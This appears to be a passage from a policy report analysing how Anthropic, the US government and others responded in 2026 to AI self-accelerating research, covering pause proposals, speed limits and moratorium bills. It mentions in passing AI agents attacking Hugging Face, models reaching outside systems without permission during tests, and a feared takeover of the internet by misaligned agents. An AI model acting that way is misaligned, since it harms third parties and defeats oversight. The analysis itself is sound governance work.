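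*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, takes a middle view. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, so companies could also copy a weakening.

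### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Anthropic had concluded that it had not crossed its research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed it in mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low at that time.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's statements about its acceleration threshold changed across three versions of its share prospectus. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and on November 2 it admitted that this had already happened. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the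 threshold on its own.

A threshold that takes expectations into account can give earlier warning than one that requires benchmark results, but it is harder for outsiders to check. METR listed Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't share, and the prospectus doesn't identify the models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its policy called for the security projects, logs, tests and reports it had already planned, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". Under the 2025 version of the policy, a similar finding could have required Anthropic to halt unless it had the matching safeguards. Anthropic had defined the older threshold differently, so it is uncertain whether that threshold would have applied.

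Twenty days later, Anthropic announced two steps that the policy did not require. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would adopt the 14-day wait between models. Amodei presented both as voluntary precautions, so Anthropic's strongest response to its own acceleration was discretionary. The formal threshold may have helped by making the acceleration harder to ignore, but Anthropic hasn't said it did.

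### Calls for a slowdown

Anthropic had started asking for a collective slowdown in June, in the same document that described its progress towards self-improvement. The company wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. Several leading companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

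The same month, Amodei asked for laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared legislators to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei proposed, among other things, mandatory testing for several dangers, including automated AI research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down as well, citing the acceleration since the summer and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

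The September plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said the steps needn't happen strictly in that order.

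Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. An agreement that slowed everyone could benefit such a company by keeping it ahead, even if its chief executive was sincere.

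The objection applies most strongly to limits that companies would negotiate among themselves. It is weaker against a law that the company doesn't write. Approval from the heads of rival companies doesn't bind anyone.

### What the extra time is for

In the September essay, Amodei proposed testing any slowdown by asking "what would you do with the extra time?" In 2023, when many people called for a pause, models were too weak to deceive anyone in a sustained way or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do show such behaviour, so researchers can learn from it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

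Under this test, a slowdown gains time, and its value depends on what people learn in that time. The test supports discretion to the extent that a pause in 2023 would have used up political goodwill when researchers had little to study. But it is a weaker argument against automatic triggers, because a trigger tied to AI self-acceleration would not have started a pause in 2023.

The test also depends on what counts as a use of extra time. Anthropic wrote in June that verification systems for other technologies had taken decades to build, and that the world doesn't have that long for AI. Governments could have used three extra years to start building such systems for AI, without more capable models.

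Anthropic's delay provides a little evidence about what a company can do with extra time. Amodei said the delay let the company move people into security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a real benefit, but the count doesn't show how serious the issues were, and fixing them is different from finding out how to align a much more capable model.

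### The November speed limit

In the sequel, Amodei lists five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and wider measures to control the pace of AI. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have long used AI for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other end is what Amodei calls "full" self-improvement, where models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

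The speed limit is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can work on its successors. A qualified agency would have discretion to lengthen the wait substantially, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The proposal is therefore a partial commitment, because the law would fix the minimum wait and the agency would decide whether to extend it. Nobody would need to know the right length beforehand, but the proposal relies on the agency to lengthen a wait that turns out to be too short.

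The proposed waiting period would probably be too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI take-off. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Companies would lose little because they could continue their research with the previous, only slightly worse model.

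A 60-day wait falls well short of Amodei's standard of an extra year or two. If the two estimates lie on a straight line, a one-year delay would require waiting about six months before each model. These figures are very uncertain because they depend on one way of modeling an unprecedented process. But withholding a new model does little if its predecessor is nearly as good, and this reason for the small effect doesn't depend on the details of the modeling.

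Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times interprets the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and the AI race, which is probably part of the explanation. But Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment and said it might grow, so some of the gap may be caution about an untested measure.

Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt even the longer wait without guarantees that its rivals will do the same. If six more generations of models remain before people lose control, and no progress happens during the waits, waiting 14 days before each model would delay that loss of control by 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome unconditionally.

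Amodei and Häggström disagree about how much worse things would be if a rival took the lead. Amodei thinks a careless or authoritarian developer would be worse than Anthropic, so stopping alone could increase the danger. Häggström thinks Anthropic's own course is likely to end in catastrophe, so he sees much less to lose in giving up the lead.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) attacks the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", because when job candidates say they chose Anthropic for its safety practices, rivals copy those practices. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but points out that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to stay in the lead, which pushes its rivals to race too. Amodei concedes that a company can spread good practices from second place, though less effectively. If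 Anthropic's safety standard is inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading it does not justify speeding up the race.

The Future of Life Institute wanted limits sooner. In September, *We must pressure AI companies*, by its policy director, Brakel (2026), called for immediate limits on the use of self-improvement. In November the institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while trading on a reputation for safety. The pledges did become weaker, but "quietly" fits the November finding, which Zinner could find only in the prospectus, better than the February rewrite, which Anthropic published with its reasons.

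### Promises that a company can rewrite

Anthropic did act on one of its triggers. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied its ASL-3 protections, and it says it still maintains protections at least as strong. The ASL-3 protections were mainly filters on dangerous requests and better security, which the company knew how to build and could afford while still selling the model.

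The company's original promise about more dangerous models did not last. It might have required the company to stop for an unknown period, with no proven safeguards to wait for. A promise to stop is harder to keep when nobody knows the remedy, because nobody can say when the stop will end. Remedy uncertainty and competition therefore reinforced each other, and the company cases can't show which would have been enough alone. They do show that remedy uncertainty can weaken a rule as well as make officials with discretion hesitate.

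They provide much less evidence about binding law. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, and must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Critics can then damage the company's reputation, as they tried to in November, but Anthropic still had a record-breaking stock market debut that month. In the terms of the earlier two-country game, the penalty for breaking the promise was small.

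A law that covered every developer in a country would also remove part of the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise, since its domestic rivals would have to stop too. Developers abroad could continue, and Amodei's main argument against a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A government could use the same argument to repeal or waive the law. But repealing a law takes longer than changing a company's policy, and the capital triggers that Congress wrote for banks in 1991 are still in force.

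## Case reports: how governments have used their discretion over AI

Governments began 2026 with very few binding triggers for AI. One was in the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Those duties require developers to assess and reduce risks, but not to slow down. Officials almost everywhere could respond however they liked to a warning about the pace of AI research.

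In February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a summit declaration in New Delhi that contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, as the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records.

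### The warnings

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that Mythos and a similar OpenAI model seemed to have alarmed the Trump administration (*If the administration panics at every AI advance*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Some officials reportedly wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug".

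In June a scientific panel set up by the United Nations warned that AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about automated AI research. Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without permission during tests.

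Mythos and the summer incidents were mainly warnings about hacking. The employees, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, were worried about AI self-acceleration itself. They wrote that there was a real risk of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition put pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

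The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, because the world lacks them, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. They accepted that race pressure discourages anyone from acting alone, and concluded that governments should start building the tools before they need them. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added a personal comment that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

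### The responses

| Date in 2026 | Response | Does it bind anyone? | Does it limit the pace of AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | US executive order on testing new models | No, testing is voluntary | No |
| September 21 | Leaders' call for mandatory tests and a possible international body | No | No, though the body might later |
| September 25 | US-China channel for AI incidents | The governments agreed to it, but announced no penalties | No |
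| September 29 | White House Accord with six companies | No | No |
| Summer to October | Federal Trade Commission inquiries | Yes, companies must answer subpoenas | No |
| November 9 | Paris Call | No | No |
| November 23 | UN request for a global framework within a year | No | Not yet |

The US government's first steps were fairly quick. By early May, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. The executive order came about two months after Mythos Preview. The White House fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still presented the president as a champion of innovation who had removed burdensome AI policies.

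The details did not come until August. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and the framework includes a classified threshold. Keeping the threshold secret might stop companies from building models that fall just short of it, but it also stops outsiders from noticing if officials move it. In September, in a letter published by the AI policy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the president to make the framework public.

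Testing before release also misses self-acceleration inside a company, which can use a new model for its own research long before selling it. While officials were working out the framework, AI's share of the research at Anthropic was rising steeply.

Other parts of the same government were pushing for more speed. In June the president told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

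When the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the two governments. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

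An incident channel could stop a hack from becoming a military crisis. It would help less with self-acceleration, which might produce no incident to report until it was far along. Economic officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Such warnings could be more useful if they covered the automation of research. But neither country offered to slow down if the other did, and neither agreed to inspections that could make such an offer credible.

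Four days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The controls should monitor capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, so they cover more of a company's work than pre-release tests do.

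The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could confirm that every control works while the company's research keeps accelerating.

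Only the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, used compulsory powers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the agency had demanded information from both companies. The agency had begun its inquiry that summer, so it responded quickly to the incidents, and it needed no new law to do so. It reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. An agency with a legal basis for asking could use the same kind of power to obtain figures on how much research AI performs.

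In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The United States and China did not sign.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres said governments were too often "playing catch-up". It also reports that he leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be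 secretary-general to press them when the deadline arrives.

### A meeting as the automatic response

The leaders' September statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) comes closest to an automatic trigger. The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

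This partial commitment would require governments to meet but leave the remedy open, so a government could sign it without knowing how to slow AI research. The meeting would make it harder for governments to avoid a decision by keeping it off the agenda. It would also bring rivals together, which matters if each will slow down only when the others do.

But a meeting can end without a decision, or governments can ignore what it decides, as many did after the WHO declared Covid-19 an emergency. Research would also continue during the talks. A holding action that began on the day the meeting was called would reduce this problem, but the leaders did not propose one.

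The leaders also left open who would decide that a threshold had been crossed. If the member states had to agree on it, those that wanted to keep racing could block the meeting. If the institution relied on companies to report themselves, it might find out late. By METR's account, Anthropic may have crossed its own research threshold almost four months before it told investors. This is a good reason to give the institution its own power to verify, which the leaders at least mention.

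The membership is another weakness. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed, along with the European Commission, but *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that did not. The day after Finland published the call, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The signatories could still found the body, but the companies they discussed would mostly be under other governments' control.

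A year earlier, more than 200 public figures had signed a letter calling for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement. The September call is weaker, asking them only to explore an institution that could respond to thresholds nobody has named.

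### Bills that fix a remedy

Some members of the US Congress want to settle much more in advance. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the idea in March as "a reasonable pause" in a release from Sanders's office. Members introduced the House version on June 24, and LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

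On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and procedures for reviewing models.

Both moratoriums would start when the bill became law, with or without a sign of self-acceleration, and end when the government had built something better. This reverses the usual effect of delay, because Congress would prolong the pause if it kept putting off the next decision. It also removes the need to detect acceleration in time. But the country would have to accept the pause even if no acceleration was coming, and opponents of AI could prolong it by obstructing the regulator. A Congress in a hurry could also end the data centre ban by passing a weak law.

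The data centre bill also shows why people worry about committing to the wrong remedy in advance. It would prevent companies from adding some computing power in the United States, but they could keep using what they have and build elsewhere. If AI research can accelerate on a fixed amount of computing power, as one growth model implies, the ban would hold back many ordinary uses of AI without preventing the acceleration.

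The ban on superintelligence aims more directly at the danger, but its definition would leave regulators a lot of discretion. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Lawyers could argue about whether today's best models already qualify. A regulator under pressure from an AI race could interpret "broad" so that fewer systems qualify, which would weaken the ban without a vote to repeal it.

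In a release on the bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office recalled that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. The promises lost force when companies rewrote them, and a law could restore it. But a ban on superintelligence goes further than the promises did, since most of them would have let the companies continue once they had adequate safeguards.

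Reports in June also mentioned a five-year moratorium on autonomous AI development. It would be the closest thing to a fixed remedy for self-acceleration, but it seems to have been under discussion rather than filed as a bill. PulseAugur's *Lawmakers eye regulation for AI-building-AI systems* summarises a Forbes column by Lance Eliot and describes policymakers as still exploring legislation.

Other bills deal with different problems. Representative Ted Lieu proposed the AI Kill Switch Act just after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It is one of the few bipartisan proposals in the area and would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to his office. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on the same day as the superintelligence ban, would have a federal agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, but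 Common Dreams reports that companies could ignore them.

A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan addresses catastrophic risks but would also stop states from regulating AI model development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) calls it the best chance yet for significant federal action and reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. If Congress passed the ban on state rules without a federal limit on self-acceleration, no American government could try such a limit for three years unless Congress passed another law.

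Even some legislators who worry about AI doubt that Congress will order a pause. In a statement from his office on a bill to study AI threats, Representative Brad Sherman said that nobody had observed the six-month pause proposed in 2023, "nor is any future pause likely."

### The case for flexibility

Londono argues that governments can't foresee what people will do with a new technology. Thirty years ago, no legislator predicted how many small businesses would grow up on the internet, and Londono thinks heavier regulation would have been disastrous for them. The US government can already test models through voluntary agreements, which give it early warning. Londono concludes that officials should avoid "rigid rules" that could stifle AI before anyone understands its benefits.

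This argument supports discretion less than it seems to. Londono's main complaint is that officials abandoned a light-touch policy within a couple of months because a new model frightened them, and that they will do so again after the next advance. The complaint is that officials have too much freedom to change course, and Londono wants them to stick to a policy of restraint.

Frazier (2026) makes a more cautious case in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, published in Lawfare. Legislators in Utah and Washington State wanted AI companion services to remind users, sometimes every hour, that they were talking to a machine. Nobody knew whether this would help, and frequent reminders might teach people to ignore important ones. Frazier proposes that laws require data collection on their effects and expire unless legislators renew them, and that governments intervene only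 for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier".

An automatic trigger could meet the requests for sunset clauses and data collection by imposing a 60-day hold that lapses by itself and requires companies to report its effects. Frazier's demand for proof is harder to reconcile with a trigger for self-acceleration, because the best proof would be an acceleration already under way. Frazier wrote in January, before Mythos Preview, the summer incidents and METR's measurements at Anthropic. The incidents now seem to meet the standard of an empirical risk for hacking. The measurements are strong enough to justify collecting much more data, even for someone who thinks they don't yet justify a limit.

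### The case for immediate limits

In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute welcomes the calls for pacing and coordination but says every country must immediately require licences for AI systems, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, and halt the development of recursive self-improvement. It also says countries should keep companies out of their markets if they don't meet basic safety requirements.

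Market exclusion gives the proposal some force outside the countries where the companies are based. Kenya or Spain can't stop a training run in California, but a large group of countries could make it less profitable. It's doubtful that the lost sales would outweigh the gains from leading in AI, and a country that acted alone would mostly deprive its own people of useful products.

In the institute's reply to the leaders' call, Brakel cites Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who has urged countries to press companies to limit self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China, and warns them not to shield companies from liability in exchange for inspections. Governments would need less confidence about the lasting remedy to adopt Türk's proposal than to pass a detailed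 law, because the limit comes before the research. But the limit could last a very long time, and governments would need some test of when the research was good enough.

People who want immediate action also disagree about the remedy. An opinion article in Common Dreams shares the concern behind the superintelligence ban but argues that Congress should regulate what AI agents may do in the real world as well as how intelligent they are. Such limits would probably have helped with the summer's incidents, but they might hardly affect a company that uses AI for research inside its own data centres.

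### Inaction, misdirected action or learning

The United States moved from rejecting global governance in February to voluntary tests in June, a signed accord in September and deadlines in December. The executive order took about two months, which is faster than bank supervisors acted on Silicon Valley Bank.

But the responses so far this year mostly concern hacking, pre-release testing and incident reporting. The employees had asked the US government in July for tools to pace automated AI research, and none of the announced measures provides any. Officials may have preferred to work on hacking, testing and reporting because hacking had identifiable victims and they already knew how to order a test or an audit. If so, uncertainty about the remedy affected which danger they worked on, as well as how strongly they responded.

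This is not inaction drift, in which officials fall short of what they had judged right beforehand, because the Trump administration never said that it would be right to slow AI research. In mid-September the president was still playing down AI's risks, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). The administration did more than its own position in February would have led one to expect. Its reluctance looks more like disbelief in the risks, or a different view of the trade-offs, than a failure of will. An automatic trigger would not easily get around this reluctance, because the same president would have to sign it into law, or Congress would have to override a veto.

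Canada's record is somewhat better evidence of drift. Its prime minister signed the September call for mandatory testing before deployment. Seven weeks later, Canada joined the Paris Call, which promises outside testing only where appropriate. That could be drift under pressure from the companies that also signed, or just the compromise usually needed to get more parties to agree. Canada could settle the question by requiring the tests in its own law.

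Officials who were waiting in order to choose a better remedy would try to find out how companies divide their computing power, how much research AI performs, and what happens when a company delays using a new model. They would also say what evidence would change their minds. The accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but it doesn't specify what evidence would show that the time had come. Officials may be learning more from the confidential testing framework than outsiders can see, and publishing the framework would help show whether it covers automated research at all.

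Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for accelerating research. Twenty-three days later, the administration's AI task force met Anthropic and the five other companies and agreed dates for safety teams, auditors, technical controls and board reviews. None of the published commitments mentions the acceleration. Three weeks is a short time for a government, and officials may have raised the matter in private. But if they have not asked Anthropic for the evidence behind its finding by January 31, when the minimum standards fall due, it will be much harder to argue that they are waiting to learn more.
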